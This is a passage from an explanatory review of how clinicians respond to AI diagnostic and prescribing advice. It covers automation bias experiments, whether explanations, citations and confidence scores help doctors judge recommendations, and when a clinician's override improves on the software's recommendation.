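Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run most of this experiment with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with advice that was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

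Inaccurate advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it. The label had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, though the effect was fairly close to significant among the internal and emergency doctors (p = 0.08), so the experiment doesn't rule out a small difference.

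A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did find that doctors were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. All the advice in that study was correct, so the result suggests that the label can raise the adoption rate but doesn't show how it affects the resistance rate. Overall, the objection holds up well, since most of the harm from wrong advice in these experiments probably doesn't depend on whether a machine produced it.

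Doctors may still be more exposed to wrong advice from software than from people. A doctor usually asks colleagues about only a few patients, and does so after forming her own view. Software can give her a suggestion for every patient before she has thought about the case, so even an ordinary tendency to accept wrong advice would have more chances to cause harm.

The explanation also affects which remedies are likely to work. If the source of a recommendation hardly matters, getting doctors to form their own opinion first may do more good than teaching them to be suspicious of AI. Every participant in Qazi and colleagues' study had the training, so the result doesn't show that it was useless; untrained doctors might have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a prompt for doctors who had already had such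 training.

### A trial with a tool's own errors

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested a model that analyzes microscope slides of lung tissue, without planting any errors in its predictions. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction and once without it. Half of them saw the predictions in the first round and half in the second. This gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, each pair made by the same pathologist on the same case.

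With the model, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. They were also faster (a median of 76 seconds per case instead of 95) and more confident.

The model was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the model. The other 12 met the study's definition of harm from adopting an error, because the pathologist was right without the model but gave its wrong answer when assisted. The 77.5% therefore looks as bad as the mammography results only if the unassisted readings are ignored.

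| | Right with the model | Wrong with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, pathologist right alone | 4,327 | 20 |
| Model right, pathologist wrong alone | 473 | 324 |
| Model wrong, pathologist right alone | 22 | 12 |
| Model wrong, pathologist wrong alone | 4 | 82 |

The pathologists adopted correct advice in 473 of 797 readings (59%) and resisted wrong advice in 22 of 34 (65%). Chanda and colleagues found similar rates, both about 64%, for a citation-based LLM called CORA.

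The 12 harmful readings are 0.2% of all readings but 35% of the 34 in which a wrong prediction could have changed a pathologist's right answer. The first percentage is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. The second is a better guide to what might happen with a worse tool, but it is imprecise because it rests on so few readings. The true rate at which pathologists resist a wrong prediction could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The uncertainty is even greater because the model makes the same prediction for every reader, so all 120 readings come from just 15 cases.

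A pathologist who was right alone also may not have had the right answer in mind when she saw the model's. The two readings were weeks apart, and half of the pathologists did the one without the model second. People sometimes answer the same case differently for no particular reason. In 20 readings, for example, a pathologist who was right alone went wrong with the model even though the model was right. This was rare (20 of 4,347), so most of the 12 harmful readings probably reflect the model's influence, but perhaps not all.

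The model tended to fail on the same cases as the pathologists. Without it, they were wrong in 17% of all readings, but in 72% (86 of 120) of readings of cases the model got wrong. With it, they were wrong in 94 of those 120. The model's errors therefore led to a net increase of eight wrong readings. The pathologists got 12 readings wrong only when they saw the model's wrong prediction, but got four right only when they saw it.

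When these pathologists missed the model's errors, it was usually because they didn't know the right answer either. More vigilance would have helped with the 12 harmful readings, but perhaps not with the 82 in which the pathologist was wrong both times. Even if a human check adds little danger, its purpose is to catch errors, and the pathologists caught only 26 of 120.

A study of live conversations found a similar overlap. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

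Seeing the assistant's suggestions made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis in their top three (75% against 62%). When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if she could see it and 39% of the time if she couldn't. The 17-point difference might be due to chance. If it is real, about 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened even if doctors hadn't seen them. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, though the team has published all of its data.

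Part of the hidden agreement may come from missing information. The assistant had only what was said in the interview, so if the doctor didn't ask whether the patient's pain got worse when lying down, neither had the answer. Difficult cases would produce the same pattern even after a thorough interview, and the researchers didn't separate the two causes.

Planted errors don't follow the pattern of a tool's real errors. Researchers can put them in cases that doctors would usually get right, so wrong advice has more chances to change a correct answer. Such experiments are good for studying whether doctors resist wrong advice, but they can exaggerate how much harm a real tool would do. The pathology trial can understate that harm, because it tested the model on tasks it did well. In a separate study of the hospital's patients, the same model wrongly predicted lymph node spread in 95 of 300 patients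 who had none. The trial didn't include that task, so nobody knows how often the pathologists would have believed those predictions.

### Whether experience helps

Experts usually resist wrong advice better, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a clearer difference in a study of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but this comparison does include readings without the AI, so it shows that the false alarms changed the inexperienced readers' judgement.

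Each doctor in the chest X-ray experiment had only two cases with inaccurate advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the internal and emergency doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some of the doctors who got both wrong would have done so without advice. Gaube and colleagues found nothing else about the doctors, such as their years of experience, that predicted who would follow inaccurate advice.

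Experience helps less when the advice is right. Senior pathologists gained 4.4 percentage points from the lung model and junior pathologists gained 12.5, partly because the senior pathologists had fewer errors to correct. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer that the AI agreed with, and neither deference nor independent judgement easily explains this.

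Jackson, Brown and colleagues' (2026) review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, though the results were inconsistent. One reason may be that "experienced" can mean different things. A clinician who has read thousands of brain scans has the knowledge to reject an aneurysm that the AI has wrongly flagged, but she wouldn't know from that experience whether a patient can afford his tablets.

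### What vignettes leave out

Wrong advice was much more common in most of these experiments than it would be from a tool that a hospital was willing to buy:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic vignettes, Qazi and colleagues | 50% (in the group with planted errors) |
| Mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues | 30% (after ten correct suggestions) |
| Chest X-rays, Gaube and colleagues | 25% |
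| Patient messages, Biro and colleagues | 22% |
| Lung pathology, Guo and colleagues | 2.3% |

When a tool is rarely wrong, a study needs many readings to test whether doctors resist its errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in one of every 100 cases, and a doctor working alone would be right in half of those. A study would need 20,000 readings to observe 100 cases in which the doctor had a chance to resist wrong advice. The pathology trial had 34 such cases in 5,264 assisted readings.

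The high error rates could make doctors look either better or worse at catching errors than they are at work. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation in a set of six may check the rest more carefully, whereas in a clinic she may see hundreds of sound recommendations in a row and stop looking for errors. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggested that this had already happened in their simulation, where 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a doctor in a clinic also has months to learn where a particular tool tends to fail, rather than the hour an experiment allows.

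The pathologists, who saw the fewest errors, resisted about two-thirds of the wrong predictions they could have resisted. But they differ from the other participants in too many ways for this to show whether rare errors are easier or harder to catch. A better test would keep the cases, the tool and the type of doctor the same and vary only how often the advice is wrong.

Experiments on cancer screening often include a much higher proportion of cancers than a normal screening clinic sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that when cancers are more common, radiologists may unknowingly change how readily they call an image suspicious.

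The participants also knew that they were in a study and that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. They didn't have to explain an override to anyone or worry about a lawsuit. Some may have tried harder than usual because researchers would mark their answers, and others less hard because nothing was at stake.

The most serious limitation of these experiments for studying missing-information errors is that a vignette usually contains every fact the doctor needs, because the researchers need a right answer to mark against. Doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial could find the planted errors by reading the case carefully, and the pathologists had the same slide as the model. In Jabbour and colleagues' vignette experiment, which Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations also lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, but again on written cases.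 A doctor who made no mistakes in any of these experiments could still prescribe the third blood-pressure drug.

Researchers could test this with actors posing as patients, as Weiner and Schwartz did for contextual errors. Each actor would play a patient whose record lists two blood-pressure drugs but who has stopped taking one, and would mention this only if the doctor asked about it. Some doctors, chosen at random, would see a recommendation to add a third drug, and the others would see only the record. The comparison would show whether the recommendation changed what doctors prescribed and whether it made them less likely to ask what the patient was taking. Even Cusacovich and colleagues, whose doctors had to ask for the facts, scored only the diagnosis and not the treatment.

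## Do explanations, citations and confidence scores help clinicians judge a recommendation?

Clinicians could resist wrong advice more easily if the screen showed them which advice was wrong. An explanation shows what led the software to its recommendation, such as the blood results that raised a risk score. A citation points to a guideline or paper behind the advice, and a confidence score gives the probability that the advice is right. Developers also have a reason to provide these features because regulators want clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation.

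### What an explanation has to do

An explanation helps a clinician judge advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, and its explanations look convincing 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance that the advice is right stays at 90%. If explanations of wrong advice looked convincing only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4. A convincing explanation would then raise the chance to 97%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to 69%.

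*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If a program solves a maze and draws the path, anyone can check the answer by following the line. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction doesn't let anyone check the prediction. Fok classified 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation made the answer checkable. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

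This striking pattern comes from explanations that Fok sorted after the results were known, and only one of the 29 comparisons was medical. Fok's standard is whether an explanation makes people more accurate than the software, but an explanation could help a doctor without doing that.

Clinicians can check some recommendations against the patient's record. If software recommended an ACE inhibitor and displayed "no previous reaction found" with a link to the allergy entries, a doctor could open the record and find that the patient had swelling after an earlier dose. But for many predictions, the reasons shown look much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns developers that the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, and advises them to compare the two sets of factors.

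### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious breathing problem. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have more than one.

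Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. For 226 of the clinicians, the predictions came with explanations in the form of heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction. The other 231 saw the predictions alone.

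Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. According to Healthcare Dive, explanations slightly increased the benefit of the standard model but didn't significantly reduce the harm from the biased one.

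One would expect this if heat maps make advice more persuasive without showing whether it is right. A coloured patch over the lower lung shows where to look, but not whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. A heat map might expose a bias by highlighting something irrelevant, but only if the clinician notices it and understands what it means.

Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants with the AI's advice detected about 60% of infections,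 whether they saw its general performance, the factors behind its prediction or a similar example.

Explanations may be more useful to the people who build and test a model than to clinicians. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. Someone who examines the whole model can find such a factor and remove it for every future patient. A doctor reviewing a single prediction has to notice the problem during a busy shift, and may have to do so again for the next patient.

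### Citations that support the wrong answer

Unlike a heat map, a citation seems to give doctors a way to check the answer, because they can read the source. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, the citation-based LLM whose adoption and resistance rates were both about 64%. CORA searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether the results are sufficient, searches again if they aren't, and answers from the passages it found.

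The researchers gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the doctors first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported CORA:

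| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When doctors thought a citation supported CORA, they adopted far more of its right answers and resisted far fewer of its wrong ones.

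The citations helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Three doctors rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of them found a supportive passage. About 85% of CORA's right answers had support, but so did 46% of its wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. CORA was right on 87.5% of the questions overall, 92.9% of those with support and 65.8% of those without. A doctor should therefore have given supported answers more weight than unsupported ones.

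Deferring to a supported answer was usually the better choice. When only one of the two was right and the doctor saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases. Even when the doctor saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75. The doctors scored 82.6% using their own judgement and would have scored 87.5% by accepting every answer. Some citations misled them, but on balance they followed CORA too little. However, these were exam questions, so the doctors could not use anything they might have learned from a patient.

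A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the recommendation is right for the patient. Suppose a patient has rosacea that causes redness but no spots, and the software recommends a cream that works mainly on the spots. A guideline passage stating that the cream is effective for rosacea would seem to support the recommendation. The doctor has to notice that the passage doesn't mention her patient's form of the disease.

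The fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% is imprecise because the lower figure comes from only 23 decisions in which doctors started out right but saw support for a wrong answer. The true resistance rate in that situation could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The doctors also judged the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously, and if so, the citations weren't the only reason she changed her mind. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations.

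The answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an open model that hospitals can run on their own computers but is well behind today's best models. The researchers also tested models without doctors, and GPT-5 with the same search system got 93.0% of the questions right. A stronger model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to reject, but its remaining errors might come with citations that are just as good.

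### Whether clinicians look

Chanda and colleagues required doctors to rate every citation before continuing, but clinicians who have a choice may not look at citations or explanations at all. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals read 12 vignettes about patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each could switch to oral ones. For some vignettes they also had an AI recommendation, with an explanation on a separate page that they opened only 9% of the time.

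Time may be one reason. The clinicians spent about two and a half minutes on each vignette, and when they opened an explanation, it took up about a quarter of their time on the case. They were often able to ignore incorrect advice anyway, presumably because they could judge the case from the patient's data, so the explanations can't have contributed much.

Software can also provide information about the model as a whole, such as whether its developers trained it on similar patients. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested such information with 32 doctors, most still in training. The doctors chose between two treatments, called red and blue, in 12 versions of a multiple myeloma case. They first saw a simulated clinical trial that favoured red, then a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient, and finally information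 about the model's training and testing.

In one version, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 21 of the 32 doctors switched to blue before they saw any information about the model's quality. Hussain and colleagues interpret such switches as a sign of automation bias. But the researchers presented that information last, so the doctors couldn't have checked it before switching. Switching may also have been sensible, because the patient had a high-risk form of the disease and a prediction for someone like him could reasonably outweigh an average from a trial.

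Another version is a better test, because the patient resembled neither the people in the trial nor those in the model's training data. In this version, 23 doctors switched to blue after seeing the prediction. When they learned that the training data had included no similar patients, they became less confident, but only three changed their choice again. One doctor, interviewed afterwards, regarded the warning as a disclaimer and "not a big deal". Keeping blue wasn't clearly a mistake, though, because the trial didn't apply to this patient either and the doctors had to pick one of the two treatments.

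In three versions, the doctors also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a matched group of other patients. Their confidence rose when it had and fell when it hadn't, but 20 of the 32 couldn't correctly describe this check.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes much less time to read than an explanation. It is calibrated if it matches how often the advice is right, so that 80% of the recommendations given with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated score helps a doctor decide which advice to doubt only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. A tool that is right for 90% of patients and reports 90% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives the doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

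In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence was unrelated to whether the diagnosis was right. Brodeur and colleagues did not give doctors AMIE's reasoning traces, the steps it writes out before replying, mainly because they were too long to read before a visit. They also doubt that the traces would have improved the doctors' diagnoses.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews general experiments in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. When the AI hedged its wording, people accepted less of its advice but were no more accurate. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed outlines of diseased tissue that software had drawn on scans. Showing them the software's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39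 seconds, which is an improvement only if they still notice the bad outlines.

Advice can also distort a clinician's confidence in her own judgement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, participants were more confident with AI support both when they were right and when they were wrong. This made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy for students and general dentists. Dental radiologists kept a clearer difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers.

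Confidence scores can also be used to hide doubtful advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes showing a recommendation only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. This would leave clinicians with fewer suggestions to check, but they may infer something from the absence of a recommendation.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and new vignettes about respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the software's prediction was likely to mislead:

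| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out more needed ones than they had without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that "defers" didn't mean the patient was free of the disease, but some may still have read it that way, the same mistake as when software counts a blank as a no. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen made clinicians think more readily of the diagnoses shown.

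A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Software that used its own confidence scores would still show some wrong predictions that scored highly. Clinicians may, however, learn what a hidden prediction means. Those who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they had without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest. But they were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with decision support may not explain the difference.

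### Facts the software never had

Better explanations, citations and confidence scores could all help clinicians catch reasoning errors, but they can't show that the woman in the earlier example has stopped taking one of her two blood-pressure drugs.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same record as hers, with two drugs listed and blood pressure above target. Nine hundred take both drugs and need a third, while 100 have stopped taking one and don't need a third. The software recommends a third drug for all 1,000 with 90% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. It gives every patient the same explanation, that two drugs haven't brought the pressure down, and correctly cites the same guideline, which recommends a third drug in that situation.

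This would be true of any explanation computed from the record alone. If two patients have identical records, the software has no basis for producing different explanations. An LLM might word its answers differently from one run to the next, but the differences would be unrelated to which patient had stopped her drug. The explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any fact that left no trace in the record.

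*Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* divides the decision to switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics into whether the patient is clinically stable and whether oral treatment is suitable, and its model covers only the first. An explanation based on a steady temperature and heart rate could be accurate even if the patient has been vomiting all morning and can't keep tablets down. If nobody has recorded the vomiting, the doctor has to learn about it from the patient or his nurse.

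Software could instead list the information it lacks or has assumed. For the woman, it might display "Assumes she takes both drugs as prescribed; not confirmed with patient." The same line would appear for all 1,000 patients, so it doesn't reveal who has stopped a drug. But it prompts the doctor to ask, and the patients' answers will differ.

Blank fields are easier to list than assumptions, because a developer has to realise beforehand that the advice depends on the patient taking both drugs. A list of everything that might matter would also be so long that clinicians would soon ignore it. One solution is to show only the items that could change the decision. In the invented clinic that scans everyone with a risk above 15%, the screen could read "10%; history not asked; 36% if yes, 5% if no", and the doctor could see that a yes would lead to a scan. If the clinic scanned only people above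 40%, neither answer would lead to a scan, and the software could leave the question out.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which concerns patients hospitalized with COVID-19, describes a similar method for numerical scores. The software fills in each missing value five times with different plausible values and can report the resulting range of risks along with the average. A clinician who sees a wide range knows that the missing value is worth getting. But the method assumes that values are missing at random given the rest of the data, so it could mislead her about a patient whose record is empty because he can't afford to see a doctor.

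The list also has to appear while someone can still act on it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes software that ran while the patient was under anaesthetic and calculated their risk of nausea after surgery. If an input was missing, the doctor could no longer ask the patient for it.

There is little direct evidence on whether such lists improve decisions. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 American adults to predict house prices with help from a model that lacked some facts about each house. Reminders of which facts the model lacked made people more likely to combine its estimate with their own judgement, but their predictions were no more accurate overall.

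Those participants already had the missing facts on their screens and only had to weigh them. The woman's doctor doesn't have the fact yet, so the list would mainly prompt the doctor to ask. The Chicago trial of prompts about patients' circumstances is closer to this case, and doctors there did ask more often. But those prompts were based on a clue in the patient's record or questionnaire, whereas a line about unconfirmed assumptions would appear just as often for patients who take every tablet. Doctors might stop reading it after the first few dozen patients said they were taking them all.

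## When does a clinician's override improve on the recommendation?

If a doctor asks a patient what she takes and learns that she has stopped one of her two blood-pressure drugs, the doctor has a good reason to reject the software's recommendation to add a third. But clinicians also reject good recommendations, so a hospital that allows overrides will get bad ones as well as good ones. Simple arithmetic shows when the good overrides outweigh the bad.

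### The condition

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the clinician corrects, and h the share of right ones that she spoils by replacing them with something wrong. If nobody reviews the recommendations, the error rate is e. If she reviews them, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations she lets through and the right ones she spoils:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

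This is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)h, which means that she corrects more recommendations than she spoils. Suppose she corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and spoils 5% of right ones. For every 1,000 recommendations from two different tools, the results are:

| | Tool wrong 10% of the time | Tool wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 60 | 12 |
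| Right ones spoiled | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The clinician's review reduces the first tool's errors but nearly triples the second's, although she is equally skilled in both cases. The second tool is more accurate, so she has fewer mistakes to correct and more good recommendations that she might wrongly override. Her review leaves the error rate unchanged when the tool's own error rate is h/(c + h), or 7.7%.

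The condition can also be written as c/h > (1 − e)/e. The left side is a likelihood ratio, the rate at which she corrects wrong recommendations divided by the rate at which she spoils right ones. The right side is the odds that a recommendation is right. Her ratio is 12, which exceeds the odds of 9 to 1 for the first tool but not the 49 to 1 for the second.

In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (e = 2.3%). The pathologists corrected 26 of those 120 (c = 22%) and gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 of the 5,144 readings in which the model was right (h = 6.7%). Accepting every prediction would have produced 120 errors, but the pathologists made 438. The model helped them, since they made far more errors without it, but on these cases their overrides made the final diagnoses less accurate than the model's.

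The pathologists had no facts about the patient that the model lacked, so they could correct it only by reading the same image better.

The formula also counts all errors equally. With the second tool, the clinician corrects 12 errors and introduces 49, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about four times as harmful as those she introduces. This could easily be true if she catches missed haemorrhages and the errors she introduces lead to some unnecessary scans.

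### How outside information changes c and h

Take again the 1,000 patients whose records are identical to the woman's. The software recommends a third drug for all of them, which is wrong for the 100 who have stopped one of their two drugs. The table compares four ways of reviewing that advice, with invented response rates:

| What the doctor does | c | h | Patients with the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
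| Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Reads the chart and rejects a fifth of them | 20% | 20% | 260 |
| Rejects the drug if the patient says she sometimes misses a tablet | 60% | 30% | 310 |
| Goes through each drug with the patient and rejects the third if she has stopped one | 80% | 1% | 29 |

If the doctor only reads the chart, c and h are equal on average, because nothing in the chart distinguishes the two groups. Any override then makes matters worse as long as the software is right more than half of the time. She would do best to accept every recommendation, even when she feels uneasy.

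The doctor's decisions are worst in the third row, even though she has learned something true and relevant. Of the 330 patients who say they sometimes miss a tablet, only 60 have stopped a drug, because many people who take both drugs also miss one now and then. The answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is much too weak to overturn advice that is right nine times out of ten. It is a reason to ask another question before rejecting the drug.

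The fourth doctor asks that question, and her ratio is 80. But her advantage depends on the software not having the answer. If a nurse or a questionnaire had put the answer in the record first, the software could have made most of the same corrections, leaving her little to correct except advice to patients who hadn't admitted to stopping.

### Testing whether experts have private information

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether outside information helps radiologists and whether they combine it well with a model's predictions. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. In one version of the experiment, 159 radiologists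 each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

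This is under-reliance, the opposite of what many of the experiments with planted errors suggested. A radiologist with the patient's history can have a high c because she has information the AI lacks, and also a high h because she trusts herself too much when the history adds nothing.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such private information that doesn't require knowing what the information is. They pair patients who are the same, or nearly the same, in the data the software uses. If the doctors know nothing beyond those data, their decisions should fit the patients' outcomes just as well, on average, when swapped within a pair. The test makes many random swaps and checks whether the doctors' real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all of the swapped versions. If they do, the doctors are using information the software lacks.

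The researchers applied the test to doctors' decisions to admit or send home emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Those decisions reflected information that a standard screening score didn't have, yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. An expert can therefore know something useful and still do harm by overriding the software, if she misjudges the facts that they both have. The test also doesn't identify the source of the doctors' extra information, which could be a conversation with the patient or a part of the chart that the score doesn't use.

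*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) suggests asking experts how much to adjust an algorithm's prediction for information the algorithm lacks, instead of asking them for their own prediction. For example, software might predict a two-hour operation from the procedure and the patient's age, while the surgeon has learned that the patient had an earlier operation abroad and expects scar tissue to add half an hour. If the hospital asks her for the total duration, she also has to estimate the part that the software predicts well, and she may do so inconsistently. If it asks only for the adjustment, she can answer "30 minutes".

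A full forecast contains random error from how people handle both the shared facts and their private information, whereas an adjustment contains only the error from the private information. Ibrahim and colleagues proved that adjustments therefore lead to better predictions when people are inconsistent, and that the advantage shrinks if they also handle their private information inconsistently. Their experiments with students and online workers supported this. It would be useful to know whether asking for an adjustment also works with clinicians at a busy clinic, because doing so should lower h without lowering c.

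### Overrides in a working hospital

Outside experiments, c and h are hard to measure because often nobody finds out whether the clinician or the recommendation was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a US health system that was introducing an AI detector. Radiologists agreed with the tool on 97% of the scans where it found no clot and 84% of those where it flagged one.

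The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned which flags to trust, which would lower h, or they may have become more deferential, which would lower c, but the agreement rates would look the same in either case.

Repeat scans provide limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the tool, 3.8% had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the tool hadn't flagged, both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The patients who had repeat scans are also unlikely to be typical.

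Even after years of using the tool, some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been close to the best balance between accepting and overriding its flags.

### Drug alerts

Doctors override most drug-safety alerts in many hospitals. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 49% and 96%. These rates alone don't show whether the doctors or the alerts were wrong.

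Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers considered 53% of the overrides they examined appropriate. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough count of good and bad overrides for every 100 alerts:

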